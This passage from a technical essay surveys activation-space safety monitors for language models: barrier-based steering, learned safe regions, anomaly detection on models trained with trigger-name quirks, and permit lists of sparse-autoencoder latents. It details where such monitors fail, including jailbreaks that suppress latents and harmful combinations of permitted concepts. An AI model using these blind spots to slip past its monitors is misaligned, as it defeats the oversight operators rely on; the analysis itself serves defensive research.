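where g is the direction in which b rises fastest at h, and α sets the strength of the correction. It then adds u to the previous activation and uses the result in place of h. A formula gives the answer directly, without a search.

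Suppose activation space has two dimensions, α = 0.01 and b(x, y) = 3 − x, so the region is everything up to x = 3. A change of (2, 1) would move the activation from (2, 0) to (4, 1), where b is −1. The condition requires the x-component of the change to be at most −0.01. The closest allowed change is (−0.01, 1), which keeps the sideways movement but replaces the outward movement with a small step inward, taking the activation to (1.99, 1).

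If the model had come from (5, 0) instead, its change of (−1, 1) would already be towards the region. That satisfies the condition, which only requires movement towards the region, so the activation would stay at (4, 1), which is still outside. Tran and colleagues say that one correction may not bring the activation inside. They prove that a violation shrinks by a factor of at least e^α at each step, which is about 1% at their usual α of 0.01.

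To combine K barriers into one, BarrierSteer uses a smooth version of the minimum:

B = −(1/κ) ln(e^(−κb₁) + … + e^(−κb_K))

With κ = 10 and two barriers at 0.5 and 0.3, B is 0.287, slightly below the smaller one. B never exceeds the smallest barrier, so if B is positive, the activation passes them all. A low κ makes B much stricter. One experiment with 14 barriers used κ = 0.01. If all 14 barriers had the same value, that value would have to exceed 264 before B became positive. At that setting, B is useful mainly for choosing a correction direction that takes account of all the barriers, and the individual barriers determine when to intervene.

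The main experiments compared the method with SaP on nine types of adversarial prompt. The figures are the share of replies that were harmful:

| Model | No defence | SaP | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 23.9% | 0.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 6.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 5.4% | 0.7% |

SaP does far worse here on Ministral than in its own paper, where it left 3.3% of replies harmful. This is possibly because Tran and colleagues trained on 320 harmful behaviours and tested on 80 others, while SaP's researchers held back a fifth of their adversarial prompts for testing, and these may have asked for the same harmful things as the training prompts. If so, the newer figures are a better guide to how SaP handles unfamiliar harms. Differences in tuning could also explain some of the gap.

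BarrierSteer was also much faster, adding 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrected, compared with 191 for SaP. It did less well against adversarial prompts adapted to the defended model, with between 1.6% and 53% of replies harmful, depending on the model.

MMLU scores barely changed, except for a drop of under two points on Ministral. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen2's score fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. The curved boundary probably didn't cause this drop, because SaP and two simpler methods of editing activations all left the same model between 12% and 13%, and making BarrierSteer's corrections ten times weaker didn't help.

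Stronger corrections cause more refusals. Qwen2 refused 28% of a set of harmless prompts with no defence and 29% with the correction at its usual strength. At ten times that strength, it refused 60%, and its MMLU score dropped by about five points.

The experiment with 14 barriers tested whether an operator could assemble a specification from separate parts. Each barrier was trained on one category of harm, such as copyright violations or cyberattacks. With no defence, 22.8% of Qwen2's replies across all the categories were harmful. All 14 barriers together reduced this to 0.9%, while flat boundaries combined in the same way reduced it to 2.9%. But a single barrier already reduced it to 4.7% on average, so it can help catch harms outside its training category. This also suggests that a barrier trained on copyright violations mostly detects something more general, such as the model complying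 with a bad request, and so would be a poor way to represent "copyright" in a written specification.

The name "control barrier function" suggests a stronger guarantee than BarrierSteer can offer. In robotics, engineers usually know the limit they want to enforce, such as a wall's position. BarrierSteer estimates the barrier from data, and Tran and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. They add that later layers can still produce unsafe text from an activation that satisfies the barriers, and that the barriers may miss kinds of harm absent from the training data.

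### Why these regions still permit by default

Both regions enclose what is safe but behave like ban lists, and some linear algebra shows how much they leave open.

When K flat faces are applied directly to activations with d dimensions, moving an activation by a vector v changes its score on face k by φₖ·v. If v is at right angles to every φₖ, no score changes, however far the activation moves. The vectors φ₁, …, φ_K span at most K dimensions, so at least d − K independent directions are at right angles to all of them. With 50 faces in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama2 or Ministral, at least 4,046 directions are unconstrained. Activation capping, which limits a single direction, leaves 4,095 unconstrained.

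A new concept's direction is unlikely to be at exact right angles to all 50, so moving far enough along it will usually cross a face. But the faces will typically constrain only a small part of the direction. For a direction chosen at random, that part averages 50/4,096 of its squared length, or 1.2%. Typically only 1/64 of the concept's strength counts towards any one face, so the concept would have to be about 64 times as strong as one pointing straight at that face to change that face's score by the same amount.

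SaP's concept encoder complicates the count, and it also makes it easy for some harmful activations to pass. If an activation triggers none of the 16,384 encoded concepts, f is all zeros, each inequality becomes 0 ≤ ξₖ, and the activation passes if every threshold is zero or higher. Training could produce a negative threshold, but the loss discourages it, because a safe example with f at or near zero avoids a penalty only if every threshold is at least about m, and the sparsity penalty pushes f towards zero. A harm that the encoder has no concept for is therefore likely to pass.

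A curved barrier could enclose the safe examples, but BarrierSteer's training doesn't require it to. The loss penalises mistakes only on the training examples, so a barrier's value elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates. Near any given activation, four barriers can respond to small changes in at most four independent directions out of 4,096. The training data contains about 2.75 million labelled activations per model, but these all came from replies to prompts about the same 320 harmful behaviours, so they may not cover the space well.

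SaP's theory starts from something much closer to a permit list. It builds on an earlier result about learning constraints from demonstrations. If the true safety limits are linear in the features, any mixture of safe examples is also safe. For example, if (1, 0) and (3, 2) are safe, so is their midpoint, (2, 1). The set of all such mixtures, which can be found without any unsafe examples, forms a closed shape around the safe ones, and everything outside it is forbidden.

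A closed shape around the examples is hard to compute. For N examples in d dimensions, a standard algorithm takes time that grows as N to the power d/2, which is N^2,048 for Llama2. Fewer than 4,097 examples would also give a completely flat shape, and almost any new activation would fall outside it. SaP replaces the closed shape with a fast classifier, but the classifier needs unsafe examples to place the faces of its safe region, and the region has no boundary wherever there are none.

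### Boundaries from permitted examples alone

There are cheaper ways to enclose approved activations. One is to measure how far a new activation is from their average, taking into account how they normally vary. If μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together, the Mahalanobis distance D of an activation h is given by

D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

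Suppose approved activations in two dimensions average (2.5, 1.5), each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the two tend to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. The points (3.5, 2.5) and (3.5, 0.5) are both 1.41 from the average in ordinary distance, and each coordinate is only one standard deviation from its average. But D is 1.05 for the first point and 3.16 for the second. With a limit of D ≤ 3, the first passes and the second fails, because one of its coordinates is above average and the other is below. Separate limits on each coordinate would miss this difference.

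If the approved activations follow a bell curve in both dimensions, a limit of 3 wrongly blocks 1.1% of them. The limit has to grow with the number of dimensions because small deviations add up. In 4,096 dimensions, a typical approved activation would be about 64 from the average, and a limit of 3 would block everything. Operators therefore have to set the limit by measuring approved activations kept out of the training data.

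Ganguly and colleagues used a separate text encoder to turn 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Ordinary distance from the safe average separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.733. Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for normal variation, raised this to 0.944. They also found that 90% of the safe texts lay in a thin shell around the average, with almost none near the middle. A limit on distance would still permit the nearly empty middle, so even this closed region includes activations unlike anything in the approved data.

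The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because with 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries. A thousand approved activations can vary in at most 999 independent directions, which leaves at least 3,097 with no variation. Any movement in those directions would then count as infinitely unusual, and the system would block nearly everything. A common fix is to ignore those directions, as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) did for one of its scores. This makes the boundary usable, but the system then permits any movement in directions where the approved activations didn't vary.

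A one-class support vector machine (SVM) does not need the covariance matrix. In its usual form, it computes a weighted sum of an activation's similarities to a selection of approved examples, and permits the activation if the sum passes a threshold. The similarity to an example at distance r is e^(−γr²), where γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Suppose there are two approved examples, at (0, 0) and (2, 0), each with a weight of one half, and that γ = 1 and the threshold is 0.3. The midpoint (1, 0) scores 0.37 and passes. The point (0, 1) is just as close to its nearest example but farther from the other, so it scores 0.19 and fails. The score approaches zero far from both examples, so the permitted region is bounded and, unlike SaP's, excludes anything far from the approved examples.

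In *Conversational Context Classification*, Pan (2026) fitted one-class SVMs to the hidden states of two models with 3 billion parameters. The permitted subject was machine learning in one test and AI safety in another. Pan trained each SVM on 20 permitted texts, and some layers gave very good results. However, the study was exploratory, and the test set had only 20 texts, so one error changes the accuracy by five percentage points. With dozens of layers to choose from, the best one may look good partly by luck. Pan also used ten labelled examples from outside the subject to choose the threshold, so the boundary wasn't drawn from permitted text alone.

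*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports a larger test on six models with 1.5 to 26 billion parameters. Detectors learned only from safe text and then had to separate safe inputs from unsafe ones. Mahalanobis distance had an AUC between 0.756 and 0.914, while a linear probe that also saw unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993. If safe and unsafe scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.914 would mean catching about 61% of unsafe inputs while wrongly blocking 5% of safe ones, and 0.993 would mean catching about 97%. Training without unsafe examples therefore makes detection noticeably worse for harms that somebody could have labelled.

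The researchers narrowed the gap somewhat with SAE latents. A typical input activated about 100 of the dictionary's 16,384 latents, and similar inputs activated many of the same ones. Their methods therefore sort safe texts into clusters and compare a new input only with the nearest cluster, using a small part of the dictionary. They prove that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of latents active in a neighbourhood, but only with the logarithm of the dictionary's size.

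Two versions of the method treat unfamiliar latents differently. The first selects the latents that are most often active on safe text and measures how far their strengths are from the cluster's average. A latent that never fires on safe text adds nothing to this score, however strong it is, so this version detects a new concept only if the concept changes the strengths of the selected latents. The second version tries to rebuild the activation from the selected latents and scores what is left over, so anything those latents can't express raises the score. That is closer to how a permit list should behave. The first version had the higher AUC on two of the six models (0.937 against 0.912 on LLaMA3-8B, for example), and the second on the other four.

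### Anomaly detection on "quirky" models

In these tests, the unsafe inputs differ from the safe ones in ways a reader could see. A permitted region would be more useful if it could also detect when a model's internal processing changes while the text still looks normal. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. The detector learns what the model's internal activity looks like in trusted cases and flags departures from it, without having to explain them.

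Johnston and colleagues tested this on models they had trained to answer in two ways. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions about arithmetic, city populations, science and other subjects. When the prompt contained an "Alice-like" name, the training answer was correct. When it contained a "Bob-like" name, the training answer followed a faulty rule of thumb that was right on some questions and wrong on others.

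The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with new names of both kinds, and a good detector would give the Bob-like cases higher scores. With just one Alice and one Bob, a detector could succeed by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. With more names, Mahalanobis distance on Mistral did no better, and often much worse, on every task except modular addition.

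The researchers tried several kinds of internal data. Apart from activations and SAE latents, they used attribution, which estimates how much the final answer would change if they altered each attention head. Besides Mahalanobis distance, they used the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. The average AUCs were as follows:

| Data | Score | Mistral | Llama |
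|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| SAE latents | Mahalanobis distance, treating latents as independent | not tested | 0.73 |
| SAE latents | Number of active latents never seen in trusted data | not tested | 0.74 |

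The last row shows the simplest possible permit list of latents, which allows every latent that was active in trusted use and counts any others that become active. It did no better than Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations. Their results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers, so switching to latents hardly changed what the detector could detect. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they came from the original models rather than the fine-tuned ones.

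The averages hide enormous differences between tasks:

| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best | Llama, average detector | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.74 | 0.96 | quirk not learned | |
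| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.80 | 0.95 | quirk not learned | |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | quirk not learned | |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. On Llama, counting unseen latents was almost perfect for addition (0.998 on average across layers) and no better than guessing for city populations (0.48) and sentiment (0.47). Llama had learned the faulty behaviour on both of those tasks, so there was something to detect. Detectors that could study the unlabelled test data in advance did better on average, but the best of them scored only 0.54 for city populations on Llama.

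An accidental flaw in the populations and science tasks gave nearly all the easy questions one answer and nearly all the hard ones the other, so even normal test cases looked unlike the trusted data. On Mistral, the populations detectors still worked well. In real use, an operator would also have to expect permitted behaviour to drift away from the examples, and would not know in advance whether the detectors would still work well.

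Johnston and colleagues conclude that these techniques may be good enough for low-stakes uses, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and more realistic tests. That seems right, especially for permitted regions. An operator can check how often a region blocks approved text, but that rate doesn't show how many anomalies the region catches. The rate could be equally low for addition and sentiment, even though the region catches nearly every anomaly in one case and hardly any in the other.

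### Unusual is not the same as unsafe

A region learned from approved examples can be used to check whether the model has done something similar before, but the operator usually wants to know whether the model is doing something harmful. The region can exclude harmless activity because it is new and include harmful activity because it resembles the examples.

Many unusual requests are harmless. One of Pan's examples of text outside the permitted subject is a request for a margarita recipe. Ganguly and colleagues group off-topic queries with toxic text and adversarial prompts as inputs their system should flag. That suits a narrow tool, but on a general assistant such a detector will mostly flag curious users.

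The rarity of harmful requests makes this worse. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector blocks 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of every 10,000 requests, it would block about 500 harmless ones and, on average, 0.9 harmful ones.

Harmful content can also look ordinary. A phishing email uses the same polite business English as a real one. A region built around conversations on machine learning may well include a request for help training a model to write scams, because the request is on topic. And if the approved examples contain an unnoticed fault, such as a habit of flattering the user, the region will include that fault and could even exclude better behavior.

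In the quirky models, the best detector on modular addition separated Alice-like from Bob-like prompts almost perfectly for Mistral, with an AUC of 0.999, although Mistral had largely failed to learn the faulty behaviour on that task. The detector was picking up a real difference in the activations that had little effect on what the model did. Detectors also flagged Bob-like cases about as well when the faulty rule gave the correct answer as when it gave a wrong one. This could be a strength, since a right answer reached by a bad method is worth knowing about, but the detectors could equally have been responding to the names.

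Some labelled harms can help close the gap. In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, unsafe inputs gathered near a few of the safe clusters rather than spreading evenly around the edges of normal use. The paper used a labelled set of about 1% of the data to adjust the scores for each cluster, which brought its methods close to the best achievable performance. The adjustment uses harms already collected to tighten the boundary around those few clusters. Elsewhere, the boundary still excludes new harms only if they look unusual.

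## Writing a permit list of dictionary features

A permit list of SAE latents is easier to inspect than a boundary learned from approved examples, because a block can point to the particular latent that was active and not on the list. An operator can write one in five steps:

1. Choose the layers to monitor and a dictionary for each, and freeze the model and the dictionaries.
2. Run the permitted workload, such as a few thousand approved customer emails at the rail company.
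3. Record which latents fire, how often and how strongly.
4. Review the recorded latents and remove any that the specification should not allow.
5. Fix the allowed set, S, and test it on approved text that played no part in the recording.

The best layer to use depends on the model. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* trained a new SAE at each of several layers and measured how well a detector fitted to safe text identified adversarial attacks. On LLaMA3-8B, layer 25 did best, with an AUC of 0.956, and the other layers scored between 0.785 and 0.924. On Gemma-4-26B, layer 12 scored 0.963 and layer 25 only 0.828.

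Monitoring every layer avoids having to choose among them but multiplies the work. Public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, have about 16,000 latents at each of 26 layers, or 425,984 in total according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). A reviewer who spent a minute on each would need about 7,100 hours. Monitoring also adds processing time at every layer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a dictionary at one layer takes between 0.9 and 2.2 milliseconds per token.

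Only the latents that fire during the workload need review, and some of those fire on almost any text. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls latents "dense" if they are active more than 10% of the time. S will include these for nearly any workload, and their presence is weak evidence of what the text is about.

Removing even a rare recorded latent from S can block many approved answers. If the latent fires at random on one approved token in 10,000, removing it will block about 5% of approved 500-token answers. The workload therefore has to cover unusual but legitimate cases, such as an angry complaint or a request that the model should decline.

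### The two-part membership test

For an activation h, the SAE gives a strength fᵢ for each latent i and a reconstruction ĥ. The activation passes if it meets both of these conditions:

- **Latent check:** every latent with fᵢ > 0 is in S.
- **Error check:** ‖h − ĥ‖ ≤ ε‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and ε is a fraction that the operator sets.

The latent check can only find concepts that have a latent. Suppose the toy dictionary again has latents for cooking, French and poisons, but activation space has a third dimension that none of them covers. S contains "cooking" and "French", and ε is 0.2.

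| Activation | Active latents | Error as a share of length | Latent check | Error check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0) | cooking, French | 9% | passes | passes |
| (3, 1, 4) | cooking, French | 79% | passes | fails |
| (3, 1, 0.5) | cooking, French | 18% | passes | passes |

The second activation consists mostly of a component the dictionary cannot express, and only the error check flags it. The third contains the same component at an eighth of the strength, and neither check flags it. A smaller ε would catch it, but ε has to stay above the error on ordinary text, which in real dictionaries is much larger than 9%.

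### The arithmetic of false blocks

Suppose 60 latents are active on each token, and each has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly missing from S. Sixty is realistic because the LLaMA3-8B dictionary in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* averaged 66. A token passes the latent check with probability 0.999⁶⁰, or 94.2%, so about 5.8% of harmless tokens fail. A 500-token answer has 30,000 active latents, and all of them must be in S for the answer to pass. In general, an answer of n tokens with k active latents per token passes with probability (1 − p)^(kn), where p is the chance that each latent is wrongly missing.

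| Chance that an active latent is missing | Tokens that fail | 500-token answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 1 in 11 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 74% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.006% | 97% |
| 3.35 in 10 million | 0.002% | 99% |

For 99% of harmless answers to pass, the chance of a false alarm on each check has to fall to about 3 in 10 million. Monitoring more layers would lower this limit further.

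The operator can use the recording to judge roughly whether S is good enough. If S contains every latent that fired, the Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next active latent is new by dividing the number of latents that fired exactly once by the total number of firings. A million tokens with 60 active latents each produce 60 million firings, so for S to be good enough, at most about 20 latents should have fired only once. The operator can test S more directly by running 300 approved answers that were kept out of the recording. If S blocked 1% of such answers, all 300 would pass only about 5% of the time.

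These pass rates all assume that latents are missing from S independently, which is unlikely. If a customer asks about taking a beehive on a train and S has no latent for beekeeping, the beekeeping latent will probably fail the check on many tokens of the reply. When 5.8% of tokens fail, the share of blocked answers could be anywhere from 5.8%, if every token in a blocked answer fails, to almost 100%, if the failures are spread evenly across answers.

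When false alarms are concentrated in certain kinds of text, most users see fewer of them, but a few see many more. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* shows this pattern in a cluster-based detector, though the detector isn't a permit list. On LLaMA3-8B, the detector used one threshold, set to flag 5% of safe text overall. Of the 98 clusters with at least ten safe texts, 71 had no false alarms, but in seven the detector flagged more than half of the safe texts. With thresholds set the same way, it flagged between 12% and 92% of harmless text from two datasets it had not seen, depending on the model.

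### Thresholds, budgets and windows

An operator can relax the latent check in several ways. The block rates below are calculated with the same 60 latents and 0.1% chance, again assuming independence.

| Change | Example | Harmless 500-token answers blocked | What can now get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Ignore latents below a minimum strength | Depends on how many unlisted latents are weak | A forbidden concept at low strength |
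| Budget | Allow two unlisted latents per token | 1.6% | A forbidden concept that needs only one or two latents |
| Window | Allow ten failing tokens in each block of 50 | 0.1% | Harm that takes ten tokens or fewer |

A threshold helps if most of the unlisted latents that fire on harmless text fire weakly. If 99% of them do, p drops from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and about 74% of answers pass. A budget does better in theory, but it weakens the check considerably, because a dictionary that works as intended represents a concept with very few latents, so an unlisted concept could fit within the budget. With a window, the model may have written a password or a dangerous number before the eleventh token fails.

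The low block rates of budgets and windows also depend on the independence assumption. Both methods allow scattered failures, but the beehive question may activate several unlisted latents on token after token, as a forbidden subject would. The operator still has to add the missing subject to the workload.

A few labelled examples can help a permit list admit harmless text on new subjects. The per-cluster adjustment in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* used such examples to cut false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text to between 0.2% and 4.1%. The examples came from the same two datasets as the test, so the result shows how to admit a new subject once someone has noticed it.

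### A permit list tested on real text

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) built something close to a permit list for Gemma-2-2B. At each layer, they averaged the strength of every latent over a text's tokens, discarded latents that are common in all kinds of text, and kept the ten strongest. Their registry contained every latent that made the top ten on any text from the permitted subject. They scored new texts by how well their latents matched the registry, so a single unlisted latent did not block a text by itself. They had no error check.

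The registry had an average AUC of 0.84 across 12 pairings of permitted and outside text. To catch 95% of the outside text, it would have had to flag 45% of the permitted text. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute these errors to the incidental entries that a registry accumulates. A latent that appeared once by accident counts as much as one that appears in every text. A longer recording would therefore reduce false blocks but also admit more outside text.

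They got better results by replacing the registry with a table of probabilities, which records how often one latent in a layer occurs with another in the next layer. They tested it on news articles in four categories, permitting one category at a time. The AUC ranged from 0.88 to 0.98, but catching 95% of the articles from outside the permitted category still meant flagging between 3% and 51% of the permitted ones. Some of the mistakes were reasonable. For example, when business news was permitted, an article on Intel's profits passed, although it is labeled science and technology in the dataset.

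The method did much worse on a dataset with 150 specific kinds of permitted request, such as banking queries and mechanical instructions. The AUC was 0.74, and catching 95% of the outside requests meant flagging 83% of the permitted ones. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, these figures improved to 0.84 and 48%. Shaheen and Mendelson think the latents are too coarse to separate such narrow tasks, many of which activate overlapping latents. If so, a permit list works best for one broad subject and is poorly suited to the specific duties an employer might give a customer-service tool.

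### Permitted ideas that combine into a forbidden one

Suppose someone asks the rail company's model which train a named passenger will be on tomorrow. Names, timetables and bookings are part of the model's job, so their latents are in S. But a reply that combines this information could help a stalker work out where to wait. None of the latents active during the reply needs to be unusual, and removing any of them from S would stop the model from doing ordinary work.

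Forbidding combinations of latents instead of single latents is difficult because there are so many to review. A dictionary of 65,536 latents has about 2.1 billion pairs and 47 trillion sets of three. Judging the pairs alone would take a reviewer 68 years at one per second without stopping. GAVEL's rules also forbid combinations, but only those that somebody thought to write down.

The operator could instead permit only the pairs that occur in the workload, but this would make the false-block problem worse. Sixty active latents form 1,770 pairs on every token, so all 885,000 pairs in a 500-token answer would have to be on the list. For 99% of answers to pass, the chance that any given pair is missing has to be about 1 in 100 million. The list would also have to cover pairs that span different tokens, since a reply may give the passenger's name in one sentence and the departure time in another.

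There is some evidence that using pairs of latents helps. When Shaheen and Mendelson changed their registry from single latents to pairs in adjacent layers, the average AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.92, but the share of permitted text flagged fell only from 45% to 39%. Sets of three did no better than pairs. They used ten latents per layer, which gives just 100 possible pairs between adjacent layers, so the test provides little evidence about the resources needed to use every active latent.

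### Representing a concept is not acting on it

A more basic objection is that an active latent shows what the model represents, while the operator cares about what the model does. A model has to recognise a danger before it can refuse or warn the user, as with the overdose in Anthropic's example. If S leaves out the latents for weapons, the latent check will fail while the model is still reading the question, whether the user wants to build a bomb or has found one.

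Checking only the tokens the model writes would let it read a question about something harmful, but a good refusal or safety warning also mentions the danger, so it could still fail the check. The operator can add refusals to the permitted workload, but this puts the latents for recognising harm into the permit list S, and the check can then no longer use them to stop a harmful answer.

Evidence from *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* suggests this is a real problem. Its safe data included the models' correct refusals of adversarial prompts. The researchers took the latents most often active on safe text and, in each cluster, counted a latent as typical of the safe or unsafe texts if it was active on more than half of them. On LLaMA3-8B, 67 latents were typical of both, three of safe texts only and two of unsafe texts only. On all six models, the overlap in the median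 cluster was at least 94%. The two kinds of text differed mainly in how strongly the shared latents fired, which a list of permitted latents doesn't capture. The comparison covered only the last token of each reply and left out latents that are rare in safe text, so it could have missed a latent that fires only on unsafe text.

An operator could give each latent in S a permitted range of strengths. The range would need a minimum as well as a maximum, because some harmful behaviour seems to involve latents weakening or not firing. Assogba and colleagues paired harmful requests with jailbreak prompts containing the same requests, and compared the latents on the words that both versions shared. They ranked latents by how consistently their strength changed across 2,020 pairs. On Llama-3.1-8B, all of the top 25 were weaker in the jailbreak version, and 19 of them did not fire there at all.

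Assogba and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks often work by suppressing latents that the plain request activates. A latent check looks for activity outside S, so it cannot detect missing activity. It could even block the plain request, which the model would have refused anyway, and pass the jailbreak version because the unlisted latents are inactive. Detecting the suppression would require a list of latents that must be active, and that list would have to change with the subject of the request. The suppression finding comes from one model, and the researchers did not test what each latent does.

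A reviewer would have had difficulty finding these latents from their labels. The top one concerns freedom of speech and assembly, which is plausible, but others in the top 25 have automatic descriptions such as music artists, healthy drinks and Java programming.

Changing the latents as a group did affect behaviour. The researchers shifted the latents' strengths back towards the values seen on the plain requests and scored safety from 0 to 100. They limited the loss on each of three measures of general ability to ten points, and the safety score rose from 56 to 71 on Gemma-2-9B and from 68 to 74 on Llama-3.1-8B. Against an attack that adapts to the model's replies, the score on Llama rose from 17 to 32. Effective protection often required changing tens or hundreds of latents, which is further evidence that single latents are the wrong unit for many harms.

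A latent with a clear meaning may still have different effects in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the next-token scores changed. For most latents, the changes did not follow a single direction. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly organised effects. Latents that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, had effects that varied widely with the word being copied.

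Any useful permit list needs to include latents that help the model copy text from its input, because ordinary replies repeat names and dates from the customer's message. The same latents would presumably also help the model copy something forbidden.

### SHIFT: people choose which latents a classifier may use

A latent can represent a concept without affecting the model's output, so one option is to select latents by their measured effect on the output. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with SHIFT, a method in which people kept the latents they judged relevant to a task and removed the others.

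One experiment started with a classifier that used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. On a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, the classifier was better at identifying gender than profession.

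To find the latents that affected the classifier, Marks and colleagues estimated how much its loss would change if they set each latent to zero. This gave a circuit of 67 latents. For each one, they read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at which output tokens changed most in probability when they removed it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including some that promote language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

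| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents removed for their measured effect on gender | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50% in the gender column, so SHIFT's score there shows that it removed nearly all of the unwanted signal. After retraining, the classifier performed almost as well as one trained on balanced data, without using labels that separate gender from profession. Choosing latents by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing the 55 that the balanced data showed to have the largest effect on gender. People could not review individual neurons in the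 same way, because almost none had a recognisable meaning.

SHIFT worked as a permit list only inside the 67-latent circuit, where it kept the 12 relevant latents and removed the rest. It also kept every latent outside the circuit because none of them had much effect on the biased training data, though they could still matter on other inputs. The task was also far simpler than running an assistant, with two possible answers and few enough latents for people to inspect them all.

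Later work relies less on human judgement. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) used a language model as the judge and extended the test to Gemma-2-2B. It selected the 50 latents most closely tied to the unwanted signal, and the judge rated most of them interpretable. Scores with and without the judge's filter had a correlation of 0.81, so dictionaries that scored well with the filter usually scored well without it.

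*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biography task with SAEs specialised for rare concepts, but without the judge. It ranked latents by their effect on gender accuracy, tried removing between one and 200 of them, and chose the number that gave the best accuracy on profession. This method needs the balanced, labelled data that SHIFT was designed to do without. An operator can collect such data for gender in biographies but not for an unforeseen harm, and so would still have to judge each latent by what it appears to mean.

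## Checking what the dictionary leaves out

The latent check covers only the part of an activation that the dictionary describes. Before relying on the check, an operator has to find out how complete the dictionary is, and "complete" can mean several things.

| Kind of completeness | Question | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Do the latents add up to the original activation? | Share of variance explained |
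| Behaviour | Does the model predict text as well when it runs on the reconstructions? | Share of loss recovered |
| Concept coverage | Does every concept the model uses have a latent? | Share of a test list of concepts that have one |

Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. Let L be the model's ordinary loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Then:

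variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L) / (L_zero − L)

L_SAE is the loss when reconstructions replace the activations at one layer, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. Concept coverage has no formula because nobody has a full list of a model's concepts, so researchers test it on concepts they already know the model has learned.

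A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be useless. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely large dictionary could do this with one latent at a time. It would just be a list of points in activation space, with no concepts in it.

### Reconstruction

The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 explained at least 65% of the variance. Delisle and Tan reported 99.96% for Qwen-2.5-7B in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) and explained why that figure means very little.

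In many models, a few coordinates take enormous values on certain tokens. These "massive activations" put most of the variance along a single direction. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, that direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance. An SAE reproduces the direction almost perfectly, which raises the share of variance it explains even if it reconstructs everything else badly. If the direction accounts for 99% of the variance and the SAE captures only half of the remainder, the SAE still explains 99.5%.

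With the dominant direction excluded, the Qwen dictionary missed 33% of the variance. Across the models tested, dictionaries with 64 latents active per token missed between 12% and 33%. These dictionaries were fairly small, with four latents for each dimension of the activation. Delisle and Tan also tried removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the output. This reduced the missing share by about a third for Qwen, to roughly 22%, and by less than 5% for the other models they tried.

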